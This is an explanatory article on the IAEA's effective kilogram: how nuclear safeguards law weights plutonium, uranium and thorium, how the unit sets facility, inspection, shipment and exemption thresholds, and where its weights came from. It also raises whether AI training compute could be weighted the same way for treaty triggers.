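# The IAEA effective kilogram, and whether AI training compute could be weighted the same way

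## What is an effective kilogram, and how is one calculated?

The effective kilogram (ekg) is a unit in nuclear safeguards law. It puts plutonium, uranium and thorium on one scale, so that an inspector can add half a kilogram of one to several tonnes of another and get a usable total. A material's effective kilograms are its mass in kilograms multiplied by its weight, a number that the law fixes for that type of material. Plutonium has a weight of 1, so a kilogram of it is one effective kilogram. Thorium has a weight of 0.00005, so it takes 20 tonnes to make one effective kilogram.

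The effective kilogram is a unit of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA's legal texts use "weight" to mean mass, but here "mass" means the kilograms and "weight" means the multiplier.

### Why the materials differ

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons. A weapon needs uranium-235 because neutrons of any energy can split it, while only fast neutrons can split uranium-238. To make natural uranium usable in a bomb, a state has to raise the share of uranium-235, which takes a purpose-built plant because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically. Both the process and the resulting share are called enrichment.

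The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the main dividing line for enriched uranium at 20% uranium-235. Below that, it is low enriched uranium (LEU), which includes the fuel of most power reactors, at roughly 3 to 5%. At 20% and above, it is high enriched uranium (HEU). Depleted uranium has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and most of it is left over from enrichment.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when uranium-238 captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 through two beta decays. A state then has to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel (reprocessing), but does not need to enrich it. Natural thorium consists entirely of thorium-232, which cannot be used in a weapon, but a reactor can turn some of it into weapon-usable uranium-233.

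The IAEA expresses these distances as time. Its estimates cover the work of turning a material into finished metal parts for a weapon, and they assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the rest of the device is ready:

- from plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 already in metal form, 7 to 10 days;
- from their oxides, scrap and other unirradiated compounds, one to three weeks;
- from plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 still inside irradiated fuel, one to three months;
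- from uranium below 20%, and from thorium, three to twelve months.

The last band is very wide, covering both reactor fuel at 5% and depleted uranium. The fuel has already been through much of the enrichment work, while depleted uranium would need more of it than freshly mined uranium. Measured in effective kilograms, the fuel counts fifty times as much as the same mass of depleted uranium.

The IAEA's Statute classes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as special fissionable material, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium as source material. Special fissionable material is not necessarily ready for a weapon, because the category includes LEU, which needs further enrichment before anyone could build a bomb with it.

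### What a safeguards agreement does

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to accept IAEA safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency's Board of Governors asked its Director General to base negotiations on that text, and the individual agreements follow it closely. Counting agreements of every type, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025.

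The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the template. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it carries them out. The safeguards serve only to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives. Under paragraph 28, they aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time and to deter it by the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that the IAEA cannot rule out being enough for a nuclear explosive. The IAEA currently sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU.

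Most safeguards work is bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into accounting zones and records the material that enters and leaves each one. The operator periodically measures the material present. Inspectors examine the records, take their own measurements, and look at the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, which the agreements call "material unaccounted for".

These books record ordinary mass rather than effective kilograms. Paragraph 101 of INFCIRC/153 sets the units: grams for plutonium; for enriched uranium, grams of total uranium and grams of the uranium-235 and uranium-233 in it; and kilograms for thorium, natural uranium and depleted uranium. The figures refer to the element itself, so an operator who holds uranium oxide first subtracts the mass of the oxygen. The accounts therefore already contain everything needed to calculate effective kilograms.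 The unit requires no new measurements, which is a large part of why it is practical.

### The four rules

Paragraph 104 of INFCIRC/153 holds the definition, and the agency's older system for individual facilities, INFCIRC/66, has the same one. It runs as follows:

- Plutonium counts at its mass in kilograms.
- Uranium with an enrichment of 1% or more counts at its mass multiplied by the square of its enrichment.
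- Uranium with an enrichment below 1% and above 0.5% counts at its mass multiplied by 0.0001.
- Depleted uranium with an enrichment of 0.5% or less, and thorium, count at their mass multiplied by 0.00005.

The second rule uses enrichment as a fraction, so 5% is written as 0.05. Squaring 5 instead gives a result ten thousand times too large. The US Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram* gives the example of 10 kg of uranium enriched to 3%, which comes to 10 × 0.03² = 0.009 effective kilograms.

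The second rule also has an equivalent form that shows better what the square does. Write m for the mass of the uranium and e for its enrichment. The mass of fissile isotopes is then m × e, and the effective kilograms, m × e², are that fissile mass multiplied once more by the enrichment. So the unit counts how much uranium-235 is present and then discounts it for dilution. Take 10 kg of uranium-235. Spread through 200 kg of uranium at 5%, it comes to 0.5 ekg. Concentrated in about 11 kg of uranium at 90%, it comes to 9 ekg, eighteen times as much for the same quantity of the isotope. (Why the drafters chose a square and not some other power is a separate matter.)

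Some details at the edges matter for anyone doing the sum:

- Paragraph 105 defines enrichment as the combined share of uranium-235 and uranium-233. Pure uranium-233 therefore has an enrichment of 1 and counts exactly like plutonium.
- Plutonium counts in full whatever its mix of isotopes.
- At 1% the square is 0.0001, the same as the flat weight just below it, so nothing jumps there. At 0.5% the weight drops by half.
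- Depleted uranium that still has more than 0.5% of uranium-235 falls under the third rule and counts the same as natural uranium.
- At 20%, where LEU becomes HEU, the weight rises smoothly through the line.
- Ore and ore residue are not source material at all, so a mine adds nothing to the total.

The table shows how much of each material makes one effective kilogram, calculated from the rules in paragraph 104.

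| Material | Weight | Amount that makes 1 ekg |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 0.81 | about 1.23 kg |
| Uranium at 60% | 0.36 | about 2.8 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 5% | 0.0025 | 400 kg |
| Natural uranium (about 0.7%) | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA (2026), in its Director General's June statement to the Board of Governors, reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of HEU in Iran since June 2025. The agency estimated that this uranium was enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). The stock therefore equals 440 × 0.36, or about 158 effective kilograms. The same mass of natural uranium would equal 0.044 effective kilograms.

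### Adding up a mixed inventory

Suppose a state has a research laboratory with a little plutonium and some old HEU fuel, a store of fresh power-reactor fuel, and a warehouse of source material. The first step is to group the material by element, and the uranium also by enrichment. Paragraph 104 gives the weighting factor for each group. Multiplying each group's mass by its factor gives its effective kilograms, and the sum over all groups is the state's total.

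| Material | Mass (kg) | Weight | ekg | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uranium at 90% | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| Uranium at 4% | 2,000 | 0.0016 | 3.20 | 5.32 |
| Natural uranium | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 5.82 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.3% | 8,000 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | 6.22 |
| Thorium | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 6.27 |

The state holds just over 16 tonnes of nuclear material, or 6.27 effective kilograms. The plutonium and HEU together weigh only 2.5 kg but account for a third of the effective kilograms. The 14 tonnes of source material account for about 15%. The reactor fuel accounts for half because there are two tonnes of it.

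An accountant has to sort the material before multiplying. Combining the two lines of enriched uranium would give 2,002 kg at an average enrichment of about 4.1%, or 3.34 ekg instead of 4.82, because averaging hides the HEU's high enrichment. The accounts list material in batches, which guards against this error, since a batch by definition has a single composition.

### What a weighted unit is for

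Without weights, a regulator could limit the total mass, but depleted uranium and thorium would dominate the total. It could instead set a separate limit for each material, but a state could then stay just under every limit. For example, 0.9 kg of plutonium, 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, 360 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, 9 tonnes of natural uranium and 18 tonnes of thorium are each about 0.9 ekg. Each would pass under a separate limit of 1 ekg, although together they come to about 4.5 ekg. A weighted unit lets different materials be added together, so a single limit can cover all of them, including combinations that nobody thought of when drafting the rule. Safeguards law relies on this when, for instance, it sets ceilings on routine inspection or requires notice of a shipment abroad.

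The drawback is that the total no longer shows which materials are in it. An inventory of 6.27 ekg could be 6.27 kg of plutonium or nearly 63 tonnes of natural uranium, and few people would regard those as the same security problem. The weights also reflect a judgement that a kilogram of plutonium should count the same as 20 tonnes of thorium, and every state that signs an agreement accepts that judgement.

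Rules for artificial intelligence face a comparable problem of adding unlike things. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total for one model is its training compute. A law or treaty can use this total as a trigger, so that a developer who exceeds, say, 10^25 FLOP has to notify an authority or admit inspectors. A plain trigger counts every operation equally, but chips differ in the precision of the operations they perform, and an efficient training method gets more capability out of the same number of operations. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. The question is whether negotiators could weight training compute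 for the efficiency of the hardware or the algorithms, as the effective kilogram weights uranium for its enrichment, and arrive at a figure firm enough to trigger treaty duties. If so, the next question is what the people who set the weights and the inspectors who check the sums would have to do.

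## What does safeguards law use the effective kilogram to decide?

Safeguards law uses the effective kilogram mostly to decide how closely the IAEA may check nuclear material, and only rarely to decide whether the material is under safeguards at all. Under a comprehensive agreement, full safeguards begin once uranium or thorium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. There is no minimum amount, so even a few grams of plutonium in a university laboratory are covered unless the state asks for an exemption. The number of effective kilograms then determines which sites the agency must receive design information for, how much time inspectors may spend there, and which shipments need advance notice.

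A trigger for training compute would have to do more than the effective kilogram does, because a developer below it would have no obligations. The closest nuclear parallels are therefore the few clauses that let a limited quantity of material leave safeguards. The main one, the exemption clause, does not use the effective kilogram.

The effective kilogram appears in both INFCIRC/153 and the older INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968). Agreements of the older type often cover only what the agency or another state supplied. A state can then lawfully hold both safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium, so INFCIRC/66 needs rules for mixing them that INFCIRC/153 does not.

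### Which places count as facilities

Paragraph 106 of INFCIRC/153 classes some places as "facilities" however little nuclear material they hold: reactors, critical facilities (experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction), separate storage installations, and plants for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or isotope separation. Any other place is a facility if more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material is customarily used there.

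For each facility, the state has to give the IAEA design information: the site's purpose and capacity, the layout of equipment that handles nuclear material, and the procedures for measuring and counting that material. For a new facility, the state has to provide this information before the nuclear material arrives, and inspectors may visit to confirm it. For a place below the threshold, the state has to give only a general description of the use of the material, its location, the user's name and address, and an outline of the accounting procedures.

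A metallurgy laboratory that works with 300 kg of uranium enriched to 5% has 0.75 effective kilograms (ekg), which is below the one-ekg threshold for a facility. With 500 kg it has 1.25 ekg and counts as a facility. The template does not define "customarily", so a laboratory that exceeds one ekg for a single month could plausibly claim to be outside the definition. The test also applies to each location separately, so an organisation can stay under the threshold by spreading its material over several sites, but it gains little because all the material stays in the state's accounts.

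### How much routine inspection the agency may carry out

The unit does most of its work in limiting routine inspections. (Special inspections, which the agency can make when the ordinary information is not adequate, come on top of the limit.)

The first limit is five effective kilograms. Under paragraph 79, the IAEA may carry out no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility, or an accounting zone outside facilities, if neither its contents nor its annual throughput exceeds that limit. Annual throughput is the amount that would leave the site in a year at nominal capacity.

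The imaginary state in the previous section had 6.27 ekg, which is over the limit if it is all at one site. The state could instead keep the plutonium and HEU (2.12 ekg) at the laboratory, the reactor fuel (3.20 ekg) in a separate store and the source material (0.95 ekg) in a warehouse. Each site would then get at most one routine inspection a year, as long as little material moved through it, even though the state's total would be the same.

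Above five effective kilograms, the limit is in working time. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the facility for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days. Paragraph 80, as the IAEA drafted it, has three formulas, in which E is the inventory or the annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

- For a reactor or a sealed store, one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days. E does not enter into it.
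- For any other facility with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, 30 × √E man-days. This ceiling may not fall below 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days.
- For all remaining facilities, one third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days, which is 100 + 0.4E.

Treaties adopted these provisions. East Germany's agreement, published in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), has the same 450-day floor, linear formula and article number.

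A plant that makes plutonium fuel and ships 900 kg of plutonium a year has an E of 900, so its inspection ceiling is 30 × √900 = 900 man-days, or three man-years. A plant that makes fuel for power reactors and ships 400 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4%, has an E of 400,000 × 0.04² = 640. Its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 640 = 356 man-days, or about 1.2 man-years. The uranium plant handles more than 400 times the mass of the plutonium plant, but its inspection ceiling is only about 40% as high.

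| Facility | E (ekg) | Calculation | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 4 kg of plutonium | 4 | five ekg or less | one inspection |
| Laboratory with 6 kg of plutonium | 6 | 30 × √6 = 73, raised to the floor | 450 man-days |
| Plutonium fuel plant, 900 kg a year | 900 | 30 × √900 | 900 man-days |
| Uranium fuel plant, 400 t a year at 4% | 640 | 100 + 0.4 × 640 | 356 man-days |
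| The same plant at 5.5% | 1,210 | 30 × √1,210 | about 1,044 man-days |
| Reactor with more than 5 ekg | any | fixed | 50 man-days |

The first two rows differ by only two kilograms of plutonium, but the ceiling rises from a single visit to 450 man-days. More plutonium doesn't raise the ceiling again until E passes 225, the point at which 30 × √E equals 450.

The inspection ceiling jumps again at 5% enrichment. Uranium's weight in effective kilograms rises smoothly through that point, but the facility moves from one formula to another. At exactly 5%, the 400-tonne plant has an E of 1,000 and a ceiling of 500 man-days. Slightly above 5%, E is still about 1,000, but the ceiling is about 949. Both formulas use effective kilograms, but the drafters added a separate test for the kind of material, evidently because they did not want the total alone to set the ceiling.

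Because of the square root, a plutonium plant that quadruples its output only doubles its inspection ceiling. Splitting a large plant therefore exposes a state to more inspection. One 900 kg plant has a ceiling of 900 man-days, while two 450 kg plants would have about 636 each, or 1,273 in all. At the five-kilogram limit, splitting instead reduces inspection, as the three sites in the earlier example show.

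All of these figures are maximums. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and paragraph 81 lists what it should consider in setting the actual figure. The factors include the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting system, how far the state's nuclear industry depends on other countries, and new inspection techniques, but the paragraph gives no numbers for any of them.

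Avenhaus, Gupta and Kraemer (1971), in *Application of Criteria in a Safeguards System*, tried to supply some. Working at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, they scored the state's accounting system from 0 to 1 (call it K) and the difficulty of diverting the material from 0 to 1 (call it D). They then proposed that the agency use this fraction of the maximum effort:

A = 1 − 0.82K − 0.082D

Even with perfect scores for K and D, the fraction is about 0.1, so that some inspection remains in every case. For the 900 kg plutonium plant, a K of 0.8 and a D of 0.4 would give a fraction of 0.31, or about 280 man-days instead of 900.

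The three engineers based the scores on points they assigned by judgement. For example, a conversion plant working with natural uranium earned 9 of the 23 possible points for difficulty of diversion if the uranium's source was unknown, and 19 if it was known. They also chose to weight the accounting system ten times as heavily as the material, so moving the material score across its full range changes the result by only about eight percentage points. Their formula illustrates what paragraph 81 leaves open, and suggests how much discretion can remain after a treaty sets an exact figure for the material.

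#### Inspection limits in the older system

INFCIRC/66 limits the number of routine inspections instead of the days spent on them. For a reactor, the agency takes the largest of three figures in effective kilograms: the inventory, the annual throughput, and the most special fissionable material the reactor could produce in a year. If that figure is one or less, the agency may make no routine inspections. Above one and up to five, it may make one a year, and each further five allows another, up to twelve a year at 60. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times.

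Research and development facilities use the same table. Material in other locations may be inspected once a year if it amounts to five effective kilograms or less, and follows the table above that amount. A simpler rule for conversion, fabrication and reprocessing plants allows two routine inspections a year up to five effective kilograms and access at all times above that.

The two systems can treat the same site very differently. A reactor with 80 tonnes of uranium at 3% enrichment contains 72 ekg. INFCIRC/66 gives inspectors access to it at all times, while INFCIRC/153 caps inspection at 50 man-days, and would set the same cap if the reactor held twice as much uranium. INFCIRC/153 lets states calculate the limit in advance, and its formula for reactors does not use the effective kilogram.

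### Shipments between states

Under paragraph 92 of INFCIRC/153, a state must notify the agency before it sends more than one effective kilogram of safeguarded material abroad. It gives notice after the parties conclude the contract, and normally at least two weeks before preparation for shipping begins. The notice identifies the material, its quantity if known, its destination, the departure and arrival dates, and the point at which the receiving state takes responsibility for it.

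The advance notice gives the agency time to identify and measure the material and put seals on it. It gives the agency no veto, because paragraph 93 forbids delaying the transfer for these steps. Imports above one effective kilogram also require notice, as early as possible and no later than the day the receiving state takes responsibility for the material. This notice allows inspectors to be present when the importer unpacks the consignment.

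To stop states from avoiding notice by splitting shipments, the drafters required successive shipments to or from the same state within three months to be counted together. Otherwise, a state could send reactor fuel enriched to 5% in lots of 390 kg, each just under one effective kilogram. States still report smaller transfers in the inventory change reports they send the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. But without advance notice, the agency loses the chance to check the material before it moves.

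The three-month clause applies separately to each receiving state, so three shipments of 0.9 ekg to three different states in the same week would need no notice under this paragraph.

### Exemption uses a different scale

Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. The main allowance is one kilogram of special fissionable material, and it is easy to read this as one effective kilogram. The clause has its own weights, however:

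- Plutonium counts at its mass.
- Uranium at 20% or more counts at its mass multiplied by its enrichment.
- Uranium below 20%, but above the natural level, counts at its mass multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment.

For HEU, then, the clause counts the kilograms of uranium-235 in the material, with no reduction for dilution. The reduction applies only below 20% enrichment. The factor of five makes the two formulas agree at 20%, since 5 × 0.2² is 0.2. As with effective kilograms, uranium-233 counts towards enrichment.

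| Material | Weight in ekg | Weight for exemption | Amount that makes 1 ekg | Amount a state may exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 0.81 | 0.9 | about 1.23 kg | about 1.11 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 400 kg | 80 kg |

The two scales nearly agree for weapon-grade material, but they differ by a factor of five at 20% enrichment and below, except for barely enriched uranium. A reader who assumed that the clause used effective kilograms would think a state could exempt 400 kg of reactor fuel, but the limit is 80 kg. The amounts in the last column are alternatives, so a state that has exempted half a kilogram of plutonium can then exempt at most 40 kg of uranium at 5%.

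Paragraph 37 has separate allowances for source material in plain tonnes: 10 tonnes of natural uranium together with depleted uranium above 0.5%, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5%, and 20 tonnes of thorium. Each allowance equals one effective kilogram, so the drafters were clearly working with the same ratios. But they did not combine the groups under one limit, so a state can use every allowance at once and, with a kilogram of plutonium, exempt four effective kilograms. A weighted unit is meant to prevent separate limits from adding up like this. The drafters accepted it here, perhaps because 10 tonnes of natural uranium is far from being usable in a bomb.

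The limits apply to the whole state at any one time, so a state cannot exempt more material by spreading it over many sites. The IAEA's Board can raise the limits for all states. Paragraph 38 calls for safeguards to apply again if anyone processes or stores exempted material together with safeguarded material.

Neither text explains why exemption needed its own scale, but the reason is probably that exempted material leaves routine verification. Material under the five-kilogram inspection limit stays in the accounts, and inspectors may still visit it each year. If LEU is weighted too low, the agency loses a few inspection days under the inspection limit but loses oversight of the material under the exemption limit, so it makes sense to count LEU more heavily for exemption. The same agreement therefore gives the same kilogram of uranium one weight for inspection and another for exemption.

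Paragraph 36 allows exemptions based on the material's use or isotopic composition, regardless of the state's total under paragraph 37. It covers gram quantities used as sensors in instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear uses, and plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238.

#### States with very little material

The paragraph 37 limits are also used in the "small quantities protocol" that many states with little or no nuclear activity have added to their comprehensive agreements. The 1974 model protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures as long as the state's material is within those limits and none of it is in a facility, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2006 on the Acronym Institute's website. In 2005 the Board approved a new text that suspends fewer measures and is not open to a state with an existing or planned facility.

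A state with the original protocol therefore has to pass two tests on two scales. The exemption weights govern the total, and the effective kilogram comes in through the definition of a facility. A state can fail either test while passing the other:

- A state whose only material is 300 kg of uranium at 5%, in one laboratory, has 0.75 ekg there, so the laboratory is not a facility. On the exemption scale, the uranium counts as 3.75 kg, well over the one-kilogram limit.
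- A state that customarily uses 9 tonnes of natural uranium and 19 tonnes of thorium at one site is within both tonnage limits. In effective kilograms the site has 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, so it is a facility.

The second state loses its protocol because the effective kilogram adds uranium to thorium and paragraph 37 does not.

### Safeguards end without any quantity

Exemption can be reversed. Material that stays in the country normally leaves safeguards for good through termination, which depends on the material's condition. Under paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards end when the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted so far that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The paragraph sets no threshold in kilograms or effective kilograms.

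Paragraph 13 covers uranium or thorium that a state wants to use in alloys, ceramics and other non-nuclear products. The state has to agree with the agency on the circumstances in which safeguards may end, and under paragraph 35 safeguards can end only if both accept that the material is practicably irrecoverable. If residues still contain recoverable material but the state does not think recovery worthwhile for now, paragraph 35 requires them to discuss which safeguards measures should apply.

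A limit in effective kilograms would have been a poor test for ending safeguards. The unit gives less weight to diluted material, so mixing 10 kg of HEU at 90% (8.1 ekg) with enough natural uranium brings the total below one effective kilogram. If safeguards ended at that point, a state could remove its HEU from safeguards by diluting it, then enrich it again unobserved. The drafters therefore needed a test of whether anyone could still recover the material.

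INFCIRC/66 has the same rule on consumption and dilution, and adds others because its scope is narrower. For example, safeguards can end under certain conditions when material returns to the state that supplied it. A state can also free a batch from safeguards by placing a substitute under them. The substitute must be the same element, contain at least as much of the fissionable isotopes (those that can sustain a chain reaction), and have a similar or higher concentration of them. A state therefore cannot replace a small amount of HEU with a large amount of LEU, even if both contain the same amount of uranium-235. The only exception is that the agency may accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 5% or less.

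### Suspension up to one effective kilogram

In INFCIRC/66, the IAEA used the effective kilogram to limit temporary suspensions of safeguards. Paragraph 24 allows the agency to suspend safeguards on material while a state transfers it for processing, reprocessing, testing, research or development, under an arrangement the agency has approved. The transfer may be within the country or to another member state or an international organisation. The suspended special fissionable material in a state may not exceed one effective kilogram at any time. For source material, the limits are the same 10, 20 and 20 tonnes as for exemption.

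This paragraph comes three paragraphs after the older system's exemption clause, which uses the same weights as paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153. The older system therefore lets a state suspend safeguards on 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5% but exempt only 80 kg. The difference was probably deliberate, since the two clauses are so close together. Suspension lasts while the material is away for an approved purpose, and exemption has no end date.

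Paragraph 25 allows larger amounts of irradiated fuel to go to reprocessing if the state offers substitute material for the period. Uranium enriched to at least 90% may substitute for the plutonium in that fuel for up to six months, with one kilogram of contained uranium-235 replacing one kilogram of plutonium. This clause again does not follow the effective kilogram's weights, under which a kilogram of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium counts as 0.9 and a kilogram of plutonium counts as 1.

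### Blending safeguarded with unsafeguarded uranium

Mixing is a problem under INFCIRC/66 because a plant can receive safeguarded uranium from one supplier and unsafeguarded uranium from another. Once an operator has blended them, nobody can tell which atoms came from where. Annex II, on conversion and fabrication plants, covers this case. The Board approved it in June 1968 (IAEA, 1968). The state has to announce the blending in advance so that inspectors can confirm that it goes as planned. Paragraph 11 sets out how much of the blend stays under safeguards.

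The first test for a blend does not use effective kilograms. The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded part supplied at least 30% of the blend's fissionable isotopes and blending raised the concentration of those isotopes in the unsafeguarded part.

For example, an operator has 10 kg of safeguarded uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 9 kg of uranium-235 and equals 8.1 ekg. The operator blends it with about 198 kg of unsafeguarded natural uranium to bring it down to 5%. The blend contains about 208 kg of uranium, including 10.4 kg of uranium-235, but equals only 208 × 0.0025 = 0.52 ekg. The safeguarded uranium supplied about 86% of the uranium-235, and blending raised the natural uranium from 0.7% to 5%. Both conditions hold, so all 208 kg are under safeguards, regardless of the fall from 8.1 to 0.52 ekg.

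The effective kilogram applies when this first test fails. For uranium, the state must then keep enough of the blend under safeguards to match the effective kilograms of the original safeguarded uranium. If the whole blend contains fewer effective kilograms than that, all of it stays under safeguards.

Suppose the operator mixes the same 10 kg of HEU into 4 tonnes of natural uranium. The HEU supplies only about a quarter of the uranium-235, so the blend fails the 30% test. The blend is enriched to about 0.9% and comes to 0.4 ekg. Since that is less than the original 8.1 ekg, the whole 4 tonnes stay under safeguards. Diluting further only brings more of the state's other uranium under inspection.

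In less extreme cases the rule divides the blend. If an operator adds 100 kg of safeguarded uranium at 4%, or 0.16 ekg, to 900 kg of unsafeguarded uranium at 3%, the result is 1,000 kg at 3.1%, with about 13% of its uranium-235 from the safeguarded batch. At 3.1%, 0.16 ekg is about 166 kg, so the state keeps that much under safeguards and releases the rest. Those 166 kg contain about 5.2 kg of uranium-235, compared with 4 kg in the original batch, which makes up for the lower enrichment.

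When the blend is richer than the safeguarded uranium, matching effective kilograms would let uranium-235 leave safeguards. For example, 100 kg of safeguarded uranium at 3% contains 3 kg of uranium-235 and counts as 0.09 ekg. Blending it with 100 kg of unsafeguarded uranium at 20% gives 200 kg at 11.5%. Safeguards would then have to cover only 6.8 kg of the blend to match the original 0.09 ekg. That 6.8 kg contains less than 0.8 kg of uranium-235, so more than 2 kg of the original 3 kg would have left safeguards.

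The drafters therefore also required the safeguarded part of the blend to contain at least as many fissionable atoms as the original safeguarded uranium. In this example, the state has to keep about 26 kg of the blend under safeguards, which contains the full 3 kg of uranium-235. Matching the effective kilograms is the stricter condition when blending lowers the enrichment of the safeguarded uranium, and matching the number of fissionable atoms is stricter when blending raises it. A single weighted total could not enforce both conditions, because one effective kilogram can contain very different amounts of uranium-235.

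Annex II has a parallel rule for blending two lots of plutonium. Each lot's mass is multiplied by the square of its share of fissionable isotopes. Ten kilograms at 90% count as 8.1, and ten kilograms at 60% count as 3.6, although each lot is 10 ekg everywhere else in the document. The rule does not weigh uranium against plutonium when the two are blended together. The whole blend stays under safeguards until someone separates the elements, and safeguards then continue only on the one that was under them at the start.

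## Why the square of enrichment, and how well do the weights track hazard?

The square of enrichment goes back to the IAEA's first safeguards system, which its Board of Governors approved in January 1961. The IAEA doesn't explain the square in that system, its two successors, or its glossary entry for the effective kilogram. A 1954 American memorandum has a very similar formula, taken from weapons physics, but the published texts don't connect it with the IAEA's drafters.

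The unit ranks the hazard of HEU at different enrichments fairly well. But it overrates HEU relative to plutonium, giving it almost as much weight although a weapon needs two or three times as much HEU. It also underrates reactor fuel, which gets a low weight even though most of the enrichment work is already done.

### From equivalent to effective kilograms

The IAEA's 1961 document *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26) covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of heat output, the nuclear material they used and produced, and small research facilities. Material the agency supplied came under safeguards only once a state's peaceful stock passed a minimum. For source material, the minimum was 10 tonnes of natural uranium (or of depleted uranium with at least 0.5% uranium-235), 20 tonnes of uranium depleted below that level, or 20 tonnes of thorium. For special fissionable material,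 it was 200 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or "fully enriched" uranium. A state with between 200 and 1,000 grams of these materials sent one routine report a year, and the agency made no routine inspections.

Many reactors ran on uranium that was only partly enriched, so the system needed a conversion. The appendix has an equation for the amount of uranium equivalent to 200 grams of fully enriched uranium:

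amount in kilograms = 0.2 / e²

Here e is the enrichment as a fraction. Uranium reaches the minimum at 5 kg if enriched to 20%, and at 80 kg if enriched to 5%. Replacing 0.2 with another quantity gives the equivalent for that quantity. A footnote set plutonium and uranium-233 equal to fully enriched uranium, gram for gram, so they needed no equation.

The document's table of reactor inspections already measures material in "equivalent kilograms". It allows no routine inspections for up to one equivalent kilogram, one a year for between one and five, and one more a year for each additional five. The table ends at 30 equivalent kilograms, with six inspections a year. The 1965 system, INFCIRC/66, kept these steps, extended them to 60 and renamed the unit the effective kilogram.

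The 1961 unit had no weight for source material. The 1965 drafters added weights of 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for heavily depleted uranium and thorium. With these weights, the old minimums of 10,000 kg and 20,000 kg each equal exactly one unit (10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 and 20,000 × 0.00005 = 1). Neither system contains a derivation, but this arithmetic makes it very probable that the drafters started from the tonnages and worked backwards to the weights.

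INFCIRC/26 contains two possible bases for natural uranium's weight. The clause on minimums lists 10 tonnes of natural uranium alongside 200 grams of plutonium, which would give a weight of 0.00002. The clause on suspending safeguards lists the same 10 tonnes alongside 1,000 grams, which gives 0.0001. The effective kilogram uses the second figure, which conveniently equals the square of enrichment at exactly 1%. Below 1%, the weights don't follow the square. Squaring would give natural uranium a weight of about 0.00005, half the actual figure, and depleted uranium at 0.3% a weight of 0.000009, less than a fifth of the actual figure. Thorium has no enrichment to square. The weights for source material therefore seem to come from administrative limits, which INFCIRC/26 doesn't explain.

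The 1961 minimums also help explain the separate scale for exemptions, which counts LEU five times as heavily as the effective kilogram does. The table compares the amounts a state could keep free of safeguards under the first system with the amounts it can exempt today.

| Material | Minimum in 1961 | Exemption limit today |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 0.2 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | about 0.25 kg | about 1.11 kg |
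| Uranium at 20% | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 5% | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

The limit for plutonium rose fivefold, while the limits for LEU stayed the same. The factor of five in the modern formula is exactly what a drafter would need to raise the plutonium limit without changing the LEU limits. Caution about LEU may have motivated this, but the formula's odd form is probably left over from the change.

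### A formula from 1954

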